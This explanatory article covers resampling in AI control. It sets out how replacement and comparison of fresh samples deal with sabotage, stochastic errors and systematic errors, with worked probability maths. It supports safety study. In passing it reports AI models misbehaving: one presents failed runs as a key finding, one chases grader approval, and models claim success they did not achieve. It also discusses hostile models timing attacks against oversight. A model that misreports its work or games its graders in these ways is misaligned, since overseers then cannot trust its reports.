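# Resampling in AI control: what it does to stochastic and systematic errors

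## Fresh samples as a check on AI work

Resampling is a way of checking an AI model's work by running the same model again on the same input. It comes from AI control, a branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from a model even if it is trying to do harm. When an output looks suspicious, the people or software overseeing the model draw more outputs and use them to replace the first one or to judge it. This is possible because a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, seldom produces the same long answer twice. Each output is a *sample*, one random draw from all the outputs the model could have produced for that input.

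Control researchers designed these schemes to deal with deliberate attacks. But AI models also make ordinary mistakes, and it isn't obvious that a method meant for saboteurs helps with those. Some mistakes disappear on a second run, while others recur every time. To see why, it helps to know what makes runs differ.

### How one input gives many outputs

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text.

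Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support agent (a model that can take actions as well as write) has a refund request in front of it and only four possible next tokens. Looking up the order gets a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0, and denying the request −1.0. Softmax gives token *i*, with score $z_i$, the probability

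$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At *T* = 1 the order lookup has a weight of $e^{2.5} \approx 12.18$ out of a total of about 19.13, so its probability is 0.637. Here are the results for three temperatures, with the scores unchanged:

| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
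| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The decoder then lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a random number in that range. At *T* = 1, a number below 0.637 means looking up the order, one between 0.637 and 0.839 means escalating, and only one above 0.981 means denying the request.

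A low temperature concentrates the draws on the favourite, and a high one spreads them out. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes temperature sampling as the method that most such models use. How rare an odd output is depends partly on the temperature. The chance that at least one of twenty samples denies the refund is below 2% at *T* = 0.5, about 32% at *T* = 1 and about 81% at *T* = 2. Lowering the temperature doesn't improve the favourite, though. As *T* approaches zero, the decoder picks the highest-scoring token every time, even if that token is a mistake.

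Many systems also trim the list before the draw. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the refund case at *T* = 1, a top-*p* setting of 0.95 would remove the denial, because the other three options add up to 0.981.

A single token can change the rest of an agent's run. If the agent samples "escalate" instead of "look up the order", it uses a different tool and gets a different result, which every later token depends on. The number of possible paths also grows very fast. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens. Two long outputs will hardly ever match word for word, but they can still match in substance, as when two reports with no sentence in common use the same wrong method.

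What stays the same between samples is nearly everything else. The model's weights (the numbers that training has set) don't change, and neither do its instructions or the material in front of it. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, puts this as

$$f_m \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid f_{1:m-1})$$

which means that each new token $f_m$ is a draw from a distribution that depends on all the tokens before it, and the opening stretch of those tokens, the prompt, stays fixed throughout. Hydari and Iqbal add that the computation leading up to the draw is deterministic if the numerical conditions are the same: identical weights and identical text give identical probabilities. Even the random number usually comes from an algorithm that will repeat itself exactly from the same starting value.

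A fresh sample comes from the same model and differs only by chance, so it is not a second opinion in the usual sense. If the weights and instructions together put most of the probability on a bad approach, most samples will take it, and drawing more will only make this clearer.

(Real systems are messier. Hydari and Iqbal list several sources of variation that have nothing to do with drawing tokens, such as live databases, web pages that change, tools that time out, and small numerical differences in how a provider's servers process requests. If a database changes between two runs, the second run had a different input, and a difference between the outputs may owe nothing to the model. Resampling an agent properly calls for a frozen copy of its files and recorded results from its tools.)

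### Replacement and comparison

*Replacement*, which control researchers also call defer-to-resample, means discarding an output that a check has flagged and using a fresh sample instead. The check can be a test, a person or another model. *Comparison*, or incrimination by resampling, means drawing several fresh samples and treating the first output as suspect if it differs a lot from them.

Both methods assume that when one sample is harmful, most of the model's other samples on the same input are fine. That is a reasonable starting point for deliberate attacks, since a model that sabotaged the same task every time would be easier to catch by other means. But there is no such reason to expect unintended mistakes to be rare across samples.

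### Work that is bad without being hostile

An *honest mistake* is a fault with no intent behind it, such as misreading a column heading or applying a formula where it doesn't belong. Some cases are harder to classify. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Such work aims at a high grade, though not at damage. We don't have to settle the motive to ask what resampling does. A missing row of data looks the same whether the model left it out by accident or on purpose, and fresh samples can only show how often it is missing.

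Companies are handing more and more of their research to AI, so it matters whether oversight catches poor work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own assessment that agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. OpenAI also warns that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people then spend a lot of effort correcting. A supervisor who knows that a scheme screens for sabotage might easily assume that any work that passes is sound.

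To see what current models get wrong, the research group Epoch AI gave six of them its own staff's jobs. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two top models on Epoch's own capabilities index, so a leading benchmark score doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the same project as eleven realistic tasks ranging from graphics to short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders in that round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment.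 In one clear failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what those models could do. There is no sign of sabotage in this, but someone who read only the write-up would believe something false and have little reason to doubt it.

Other reports describe similar failures. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* finds that weaker models miss files or hand in unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only when several sources are combined. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* covers a study of 936 research papers by AI agents, in which agents frequently overlooked errors in experimental code when reviewers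 had only the papers' text. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that models asked to invent a new training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-designed method, and they warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Researchers disagree about whether poor work or sabotage is the larger danger. Those who worry more about sabotage argue that a hostile model could choose when to attack, and that one well-placed attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes. Others argue that mistakes are already common and do the most harm in research whose results are hard to verify, including AI safety research. Mowshowitz sees very high intelligence and very low wisdom in GPT-6.2 Astra, and calls this a nightmare combination at a time when labs are automating AI research. Much of the dispute depends on how likely future models are to have hostile aims,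 which evidence about today's errors can't settle. Someone who thinks sabotage is the greater threat still has reason to ask what resampling does to mistakes, because the same system will have to deal with both.

### A dropped row and a wrong test

Suppose someone has an AI analyse a dataset twenty times, with the same input each time. In 1 of the 20 samples, it accidentally drops a row. In 19, it uses a statistical test that does not fit the data, such as one that treats repeated measurements of the same patient as if they came from different patients.

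The dropped row is like the refund denial at *T* = 1, an unlikely draw. If a check flags that sample, the next one will very probably have all its rows. Comparing samples also exposes the error, since the other analyses all contain one more row. The wrong test is more like the order lookup, which the model's probabilities favour. A replacement will very probably use the same wrong test, and fresh samples compared with the first will agree with it. The wrong test is probably also the more damaging fault, because losing one row from a large dataset usually shifts the result only a little, while a test that counts the same patients repeatedly can make noise look like a real effect.

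The example suggests a general argument against relying on resampling for this purpose:

1. Resampling helps where the next sample is likely to lack the fault.
2. Honest mistakes often return in the next sample.
3. A fault that returns yields neither a clean replacement nor a contrast.

So resampling leaves much unreliable work unchanged. Sampling a model several times and taking the most common answer would seem to have the same problem, since the most common choice of test in the example is wrong.

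The argument's strength depends mostly on the word "often" in the second premise, which has to be tested empirically. The example assumes rates of 1 in 20 and 19 in 20, but real tasks may lie anywhere between and surely differ from one another. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so a second sample would probably fix a bad one. Astra's token budget is harder to classify. It may have been a slip that the next run would have avoided, or the model may set up that experiment the same way nearly every time, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

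Ordinary success rates don't separate stochastic from systematic errors either. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark on all five independent attempts. For each question in the other 37.5%, at least one attempt failed, but the published figure doesn't show how many. A fresh sample would correct most of those failures if usually only one of the five attempts failed, but would help very little if usually all five did.

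The third premise also has a gap. A model can fail on every sample but in different ways, for example with a different wrong test in each. None of those samples would be a clean replacement, but they would still differ considerably from each other.

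## Stochastic errors, systematic errors and recurrent failure

The dropped row and the wrong test lie near opposite ends of a scale. A *stochastic error* appears in some samples on an input but not in most others. A *systematic error* is the same mistake in most or all samples. *Recurrent failure* is broader than systematic error and means that most or all samples are wrong, whether or not they are wrong in the same way. These labels are rough, but some probability theory makes them precise enough to calculate with.

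### How likely a second failure is

If every output on a task *x* is either right or wrong, *p*(*x*) is the probability that a sampled output is wrong. (Work graded out of 100 needs a pass mark first.) In the data analysis, *p* would be 0.05 if the dropped row were the only fault, and 0.95 if the wrong test were the only fault.

The average of *p* over all tasks is μ, the ordinary error rate. Now pick a task at random, draw one sample, and score it 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of that score, meaning its average squared distance from μ, is μ(1−μ), and it splits into two parts:

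$$\mu(1-\mu) = E[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here *E* stands for the average over tasks. To check the split, write the first part as $\mu - E[p^2]$ and the second as $E[p^2] - \mu^2$; the $E[p^2]$ terms cancel. The first part is variation within tasks, where the same task comes out right on one run and wrong on the next. The second is variation between tasks, because the model finds some harder than others. The *failure correlation* ρ is the between-task share of the total:

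$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

ρ is the correlation between the scores of two samples drawn on the same randomly chosen task. Once the task is fixed, the two draws are independent, so both are wrong with probability $p^2$. Averaged over all tasks, this probability is $E[p^2] = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. If the two failures were independent overall, it would be $\mu^2$. The excess, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, is the covariance of the two scores, and dividing it by the variance of a single score gives ρ.

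The chance that the second sample is wrong, given that the first was, follows in one line:

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{\mu} = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu} = \mu + \rho(1-\mu)$$

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, applied this reasoning to programs that separate teams write to the same specification, so that a majority can outvote a faulty one. Instead of *p*(*x*), they used the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. They proved that the programs fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input. They illustrated this with two similar coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with the conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time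 instead of the 25% expected under independence, a correlation of only 0.04.

The chance that a second attempt fails, given that the first did, can be much larger than the overall failure rate. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this line of research, works through an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two such programs both fail 0.37% of the time. So if the first program fails, the second fails with a probability of about 64%. According to the review, this is because a failure is evidence that the input is hard, and a hard input is likely to make the next program fail too. A low overall error rate is therefore little evidence that a second attempt will succeed where the first failed.

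### One error rate, different futures

Here are three imaginary models, each wrong 20% of the time:

| Where the model fails | Variation within tasks | Variation between tasks | ρ | Second sample wrong if the first was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time in five on every task | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Two times in five on half the tasks, never on the rest | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Always on a fifth of the tasks, never on the rest | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 100% |

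Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks and get 20 wrong. One has a one-in-five chance of failing any task, so a second attempt at those 20 will fix about 16. The other always fails the same 20 tasks, so a second attempt will fix none. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish between the two models.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of spreadsheet questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if errors are independent across attempts (ρ = 0), to 37.5%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong (ρ = 1).

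ρ measures how much a first failure raises the chance of a second above the average error rate, so failures can recur often even when ρ is low. For example, a model that fails nine times in ten on every task has ρ = 0, but its failures recur 90% of the time.

ρ also depends on the choice of tasks. If a model is wrong half the time on each of 50 tasks, ρ is 0. Adding 50 tasks that it never gets wrong raises ρ to one third, although the chance that the model fails the same task again after failing it once is still 50%. Two models' values of ρ are therefore comparable only if the models attempted the same tasks.

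The correlation ρ also does not determine the chance of failure after the second sample. In the middle row of the table, a task that has failed twice has a 40% chance of failing a third time. A model that always fails on one task in 17 and fails 15% of the time on the others has the same μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, but its chance of a third failure after two is about 78%, because a task that has failed twice is probably one that it always fails. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could capture all the complexity, and worked with the whole distribution of difficulty.

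Researchers who test AI agents usually call this ratio the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, a name from psychology and medicine. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting it next to accuracy. Their example is two agents that are both right 73% of the time, with coefficients of 0.66 and 0.30. By the formula above, after a failure the first agent fails again on the next run about 75% of the time, and the second about 49%. Mustahsan and colleagues count the higher coefficient as better reliability, which makes sense for someone who wants predictable results, but at equal accuracy the lower coefficient is better for someone who hopes a second run will succeed where the first failed.

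The ratio's meaning depends on how the data are grouped. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, groups repeated attempts by task, as in the derivation here. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ratio to find out how much different configurations of an agent really differ. Because tasks also differ, pooling raw scores from several tasks would push the ratio above its value for any one of them, so the researchers first subtract each task's average. Doing that here would remove the variation between tasks that ρ is meant to capture.

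Estimating ρ from only a few runs per task can overstate it. Suppose every task really has *p* = 0.2 and someone runs each one five times. By luck, some tasks will show no failures and others three. Treating those differences as real differences between tasks gives a ρ of about 0.17, when the true value is zero. Mustahsan and colleagues saw their estimates fall as they added runs, and settle after 8 to 16 runs per question on simpler tasks and about 32 on the hardest.

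### Failing again and making the same mistake again

So far this section has treated all wrong outputs alike. Eckhardt and Lee distinguished faults that produce different outputs on the same input from related faults that produce identical wrong outputs. They counted both as failures because they had in mind critical software such as flight control, where they assumed nobody could step in when the programs disagreed. Someone checking research usually can step in, so a disagreement may be useful.

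Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the difference with a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question eight times. Three answers are right, and the other five are 42, 42, 42, 40 and 45. Then *C* = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3, because three of the ten possible pairs of wrong answers match. The index would be 1 if all five were 42 and 0 if all five were different. It is calculated only from the wrong answers, so it is undefined when there are fewer than two.

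The form of the question affects *C*. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two independent wrong guesses will match at least a third of the time on average, even if the model has no misconception. For longer outputs, someone also has to decide which mistakes count as the same. Althoubi matches answers exactly after standardising their format. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of errors that language models repeat, treats two responses as equivalent if each implies the other. Neither rule would help much with two twenty-page analyses that use the same wrong test and differ in everything else, so a person would have to compare the methods.

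If the first sample on a task is wrong, the next one is wrong with probability *p* and repeats the same mistake with probability *p* × *C*. That gives four combinations, here with illustrative numbers:

| How the model fails on the task | *p* | *C* | Next sample is wrong | Next sample repeats the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom, in the same way | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Seldom, in different ways | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.5% |
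| Usually, in the same way | 0.95 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Usually, in different ways | 0.95 | 0.1 | 95% | 9.5% |

Rare and frequent failures can each take the same form every time or vary between runs. A model that occasionally reads 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March makes the same rare error each time. Rare errors can also differ, as when a model drops a row in one run and mistypes a constant in another. A model that often chooses the wrong statistical test fails in much the same way each time. When a proof is too hard for the model, nearly every attempt may fail, but at a different step.

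Replacing a wrong output fails if the next sample is also wrong, whereas comparing the two misses the error only if they are wrong in the same way. This difference hardly matters for rare failures, because two samples seldom both fail. It matters a great deal for the hard proof, because nearly every new attempt will be wrong but different from the first. Comparison will therefore usually show that something is wrong, but replacement will rarely produce a correct proof.

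### Cases that don't fit neatly

A mistake that appears in 60% of samples is systematic under the definition, because most samples contain it. But a fresh sample has a 40% chance of avoiding it, compared with 5% for the wrong test. If the rate fell from 51% to 49%, the mistake would no longer count as systematic, even though a fresh sample's chance of avoiding it would rise only from 49% to 51%.

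*Too Consistent to Detect* sets a much stricter threshold, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 random samples and the answer from always choosing the highest-scoring token are all equivalent and wrong. A mistake with a 60% rate would appear in all 15 samples about once in 2,100 tries. Even the wrong test, with a rate of 19 in 20, would do so only 46% of the time. A strict threshold is useful for finding extreme cases to study, but it groups many mistakes that usually recur with mistakes that hardly ever do. Reporting the rate of each mistake avoids this problem.

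Suppose two different wrong answers each appear in half the samples, so *p* = 1 and *C* = 0.5. Failure is certain, but neither answer appears in most samples, so this is recurrent failure without a systematic error, provided the two answers really are different mistakes. They may not be if, for example, half the samples use a t-test and half use a rank test, and both ignore that some measurements come from the same patient. Classifying the errors by test gives two mistakes, each in half the samples, while classifying them by their shared false assumption gives one mistake in every sample. Both classifications are accurate, but the second is more useful for correcting the work.

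An agent might misread a column of weights in pounds as kilograms at the start of a long analysis, then use the wrong unit in forty later calculations. Someone reading the *transcript*, the full record of that run, would see the same error over and over and might well call it systematic. But if only one run in twenty begins with the misreading, the error is stochastic across samples.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split models' errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, and called failures incoherent when variance dominates. Critics objected that coherence usually means something else, such as pursuing a goal steadily. Ethan Perez, a co-author, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the paper had measured. He distinguished this from error consistency within a context, meaning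 whether the errors in a single transcript are highly correlated.

Stochastic errors can also cause recurrent failure if a task is long enough. If a task has fifty steps and an independent 5% chance of a slip at each, about 92% of samples will contain at least one slip. The set of slips will usually differ from sample to sample.

There is some evidence that a single early slip does not often decide the outcome. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times using software tools. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely their tool choices matched those in successful runs by other model families. After one unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. But Lee found no significant difference between successful and failed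 runs through the first half of the work; one appeared only at the three-quarter mark. Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually rather than through a single early wrong turn. However, the measure covers only which tools an agent used, so an agent that misread pounds as kilograms and then called the usual tools would look normal.

Whether an error is stochastic or systematic also depends on where resampling starts. If someone draws a new sample from the beginning, the misread unit will probably disappear, so the error is stochastic given the original task. If they keep the transcript so far and resample only the later steps, the misreading is part of the input and most new samples may well inherit it, which makes the error systematic given that transcript.

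Some mistakes depend on how the instructions are worded. Suppose a model always takes "biweekly" to mean twice a week when the user means every two weeks. Resampling with the same instructions will repeat the mistake every time, but changing the word to "every two weeks" will remove it. If half of all users choose each wording, the overall error rate is 50%, and all the variation is between wordings.

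*Modelling software design diversity* describes an experiment on ordinary software in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made a program fail and tried again with slightly different ones. The second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Althoubi cites a related result for language models, in which Ding shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions and the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the original agreement had come from the position of the options rather than their content.

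### Stable under what?

Measurement science has long dealt with this ambiguity. JCGM, the international committee behind the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as whatever part of the error stays the same, or changes predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. The definition therefore depends on what counts as repeating it. JCGM's repeatability conditions keep the procedure, operators, instrument and location the same over a short period. Its reproducibility conditions vary the location, operators and instruments.

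Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025), in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, point out that a hospital laboratory analyser's bias can be constant through one day's repeated measurements and different the next day. Over a month, those daily shifts widen the spread of results and look like random scatter. The paper's formula for long-run variance adds the variance of the daily biases to the variance within a day, just as the formula for μ(1−μ) adds variation between tasks to variation within them.

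Some metrologists say that a shifting bias becomes random over time. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss reject this because the error is the same and only the conditions of measurement have changed. The dispute is partly about whether "systematic" should describe an error's source or its behaviour under repeated measurement. For resampling, the behaviour matters, regardless of the source.

Drawing twenty samples from one model on one frozen input comes close to repeatability conditions. A mistake that appears in all twenty may still disappear with different wording, a different model or different tools, just as the analyser's bias may be different tomorrow. "Systematic" always means stable under a particular kind of variation, so the term is incomplete unless that variation is specified. JCGM advises stating, as far as practical, which conditions changed between measurements and which did not. For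 the wrong test, that would mean reporting that it appeared in 19 of 20 samples with the model, temperature, instructions and data held fixed.

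## What drawing a replacement does to each kind of error

The effect of a replacement depends on *p*, the chance that a sample on the task is wrong, and on the check that decides when to replace. The check has a detection rate *d*, the chance that it flags a wrong output, and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that it flags a right one. The examples here use *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, which would be a fairly good check, and assume that both rates stay the same from draw to draw.

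### One replacement

Suppose an overseer draws one new sample whenever the check flags the first, and uses the new one without checking it. The result can be wrong in two ways. The first sample may be wrong and get past the check, which has probability *p*(1−*d*). Or the check may flag the first sample, rightly or wrongly, and the new one may be wrong. A flag has probability *pd* + (1−*p*)*f*, and the new sample is wrong with probability *p*, so the remaining error is

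$$p(1-d) + [pd + (1-p)f]\,p$$

For the dropped row, with *p* = 0.05, the error rate after one replacement is 0.01 + 0.0875 × 0.05, or about 1.4%. For the wrong statistical test, with *p* = 0.95, it is 0.19 + 0.7625 × 0.95, or about 91%. One replacement therefore removes 71% of the errors on the first task and less than 4% of those on the second.

Oddly, both error rates fall by the same amount, about 3.6 percentage points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

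$$p - (d-f)\,p(1-p)$$

The reduction is (*d*−*f*)*p*(1−*p*), so it is the same for error rates of *p* and 1−*p*. The first task has few errors, which a new sample nearly always fixes, while the second has many that a new sample hardly ever fixes. The reduction is largest at *p* = 0.5, where this check lowers the error rate from 50% to about 31%.

The term *p*(1−*p*) is also the within-task part when μ(1−μ) is split into variation within tasks and variation between tasks. Averaged over many tasks, one replacement therefore removes a fraction *d*−*f* of the variation within tasks and none of the variation between them.

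### Redrawing until the check accepts

The overseer could also check each replacement and keep drawing until one passes. Each draw is either wrong and accepted, with probability *p*(1−*d*), or right and accepted, with probability (1−*p*)(1−*f*), or flagged. A flag only leads to another draw with the same probabilities. The chance that the final output is wrong is therefore the share of wrong outputs among accepted ones:

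$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Here are the results for both tasks. The last row repeats the calculation for a check that never catches the mistake (*d* = 0).

| Procedure | Dropped row | Wrong statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first sample | 5% | 95% |
| Replace once if flagged | 1.4% | 91% |
| Redraw until accepted | 1.1% | 80% |
| Redraw until accepted, *d* = 0 | 5.2% | 95.2% |

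In the third row, the overseer draws an average of 1.1 samples for the first task and 4.2 for the second. In the last row, resampling does slightly worse than using the first sample, because the check discards only right outputs. If the check flagged right and wrong outputs equally often (*d* = *f*), the error would not change, however many samples the overseer drew.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows that acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by a fixed ratio, here (1−*f*)/(1−*d*) = 4.75. This raises the odds from 19 to 1 to about 90 to 1 on the dropped-row task, but only from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4 on the wrong-test task, which is why 80% of accepted outputs there are still wrong. The check is equally informative on both tasks, but the wrong-test task starts with much lower odds. To get the wrong test down to 5% of accepted outputs, the check would have to detect about 99.7% of wrong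 ones.

An overseer also needs a rule for what to do when the draws run out. One option is to use the last sample anyway, which gives an error rate between the figures for one replacement and unlimited replacements. On the wrong-test task, it is about 84% after five replacements. The other option is to use only accepted outputs and submit nothing if there are none. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the cap on draws then has no effect on the error rate among accepted outputs, which is 80% on the wrong-test task whether the cap is one draw or fifty. A higher cap only raises the chance of getting an accepted output, from 24% with one draw to 74% with five.

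Rejecting an output without drawing a replacement can also reduce the number of tasks completed. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed a coding agent whose patches were scored by another model. With only one attempt per issue, rejecting low-scoring patches cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and there was no second attempt.

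### The average over many tasks

With a perfect check (*d* = 1, *f* = 0) and one redraw, the output is wrong only if both samples are wrong, so the remaining error rate on a task is *p*². Its average over tasks is the chance of a double failure from the previous section, $E[p^2] = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$.

Eckhardt and Lee found the same formula for two separately written programs failing on the same input. In one of their invented examples, the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 4 inputs in 100 million. The variance raises that to about 6 in a million, nearly 150 times as many, even though at most one program in ten fails on any given input.

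The variance also explains why a second attempt helps only one of the two models from the previous section, each of which is wrong 20% of the time.

With up to *k* redraws, an error remains only if all *k* + 1 samples are wrong, so the remaining error rate is $E[p^{k+1}]$. Suppose that 95 of 100 tasks are like the dropped row and five are like the wrong test. Without redraws, the model is wrong 9.5% of the time, and half of its errors come from the five hard tasks. One redraw lowers the error rate to 4.75%, a second lowers it only to 4.3%, and ten still leave it at 2.8%. The first redraw removes nearly all the errors on the 95 easier tasks, so almost all the remaining errors are on the five hard ones.

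Real success rates are often this uneven. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early and on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*, drawing 10,000 samples per problem from several models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, was right in at least three quarters of its samples on 84 of 128 grade-school word problems, and in a tenth or less on five.

On harder mathematics problems, the same model's average success rate was 27% per attempt. Iyengar reanalysed those samples and found that this average is a poor guide to how much repeated attempts help. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

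Those are old models, but errors are still uneven in newer ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra chains of modular arithmetic on 16-digit numbers and found that its chance of a wrong sample varied so sharply from one point in a chain to another that a single error rate did not describe the data.

### Mistakes that the check misses

So far *d* has been the same for every mistake on a task. Suppose instead that 80% of samples drop a row, which the check always catches, 10% use the wrong statistical test, which it never catches, and 10% are sound. Redrawing until the check accepts removes every sample with a dropped row and leaves equal numbers of wrong tests and sound analyses. The total error rate falls from 90% to 50%, but the share of samples with the wrong test rises from 10% to 50%, because repeated redrawing filters out only the errors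 the check can catch.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this on programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used the original software tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as an imperfect check, and treated much longer test suites for the same tasks as the truth. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then counted the *false positives*, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the longer ones.

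One of these programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The short tests contained only whole numbers, so the program would pass them every time.

False positives limit how accurate resampling can make a model. If a model keeps drawing until a program passes the tests, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. In many cases, the limit was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, a much stronger model, achieved in one attempt, so the weaker model could not match it with any number of draws. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

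Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They scored a correct program as 1, no program as 0, and a false positive as a penalty, and assumed that computing cost nothing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not find a reason for the difference.

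Programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong, even though each draw is independent of the last, because the tasks still without an accepted program are increasingly the hard ones. In the simplified version that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of samples correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests catch three quarters of wrong programs and never reject a right one. With those figures, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. By the second attempt most of the easy tasks have dropped out, and the share rises to 42%. On the third it is 58%.

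*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts regraded answers that an automatic check had accepted and found more wrong ones where the model had needed more attempts. AI judges given the same job underestimated how many were wrong.

Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the short tests more often, from 1.5% of wrong programs for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. If the weaker model were wrong 90% of the time and the stronger one 10%, wrong programs would make up about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs and 3% of the stronger model's. The stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger fraction of them. The detection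 rate *d* therefore depends on both the check and the model, and a rate measured on last year's model may be much too high for this year's.

Zhao and colleagues prove the table's formula for retrying until acceptance and extend it to an agent that must complete a chain of dependent steps, where *t* checks must all accept each output. If the checks err independently, each additional check multiplies the odds of being right by the same ratio as the first. Three independent checks with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 would reduce the error on the wrong-test task from 95% to about 15%, but would take roughly 20 draws.

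The independence of the checks matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues also cover checks whose chance of accepting depends on the particular output. Suppose each check misses a fifth of wrong outputs, as before, but they all miss the same fifth. Three checks then leave an error of about 82%, slightly worse than one check, because the extra two catch no additional wrong outputs and only add false alarms.

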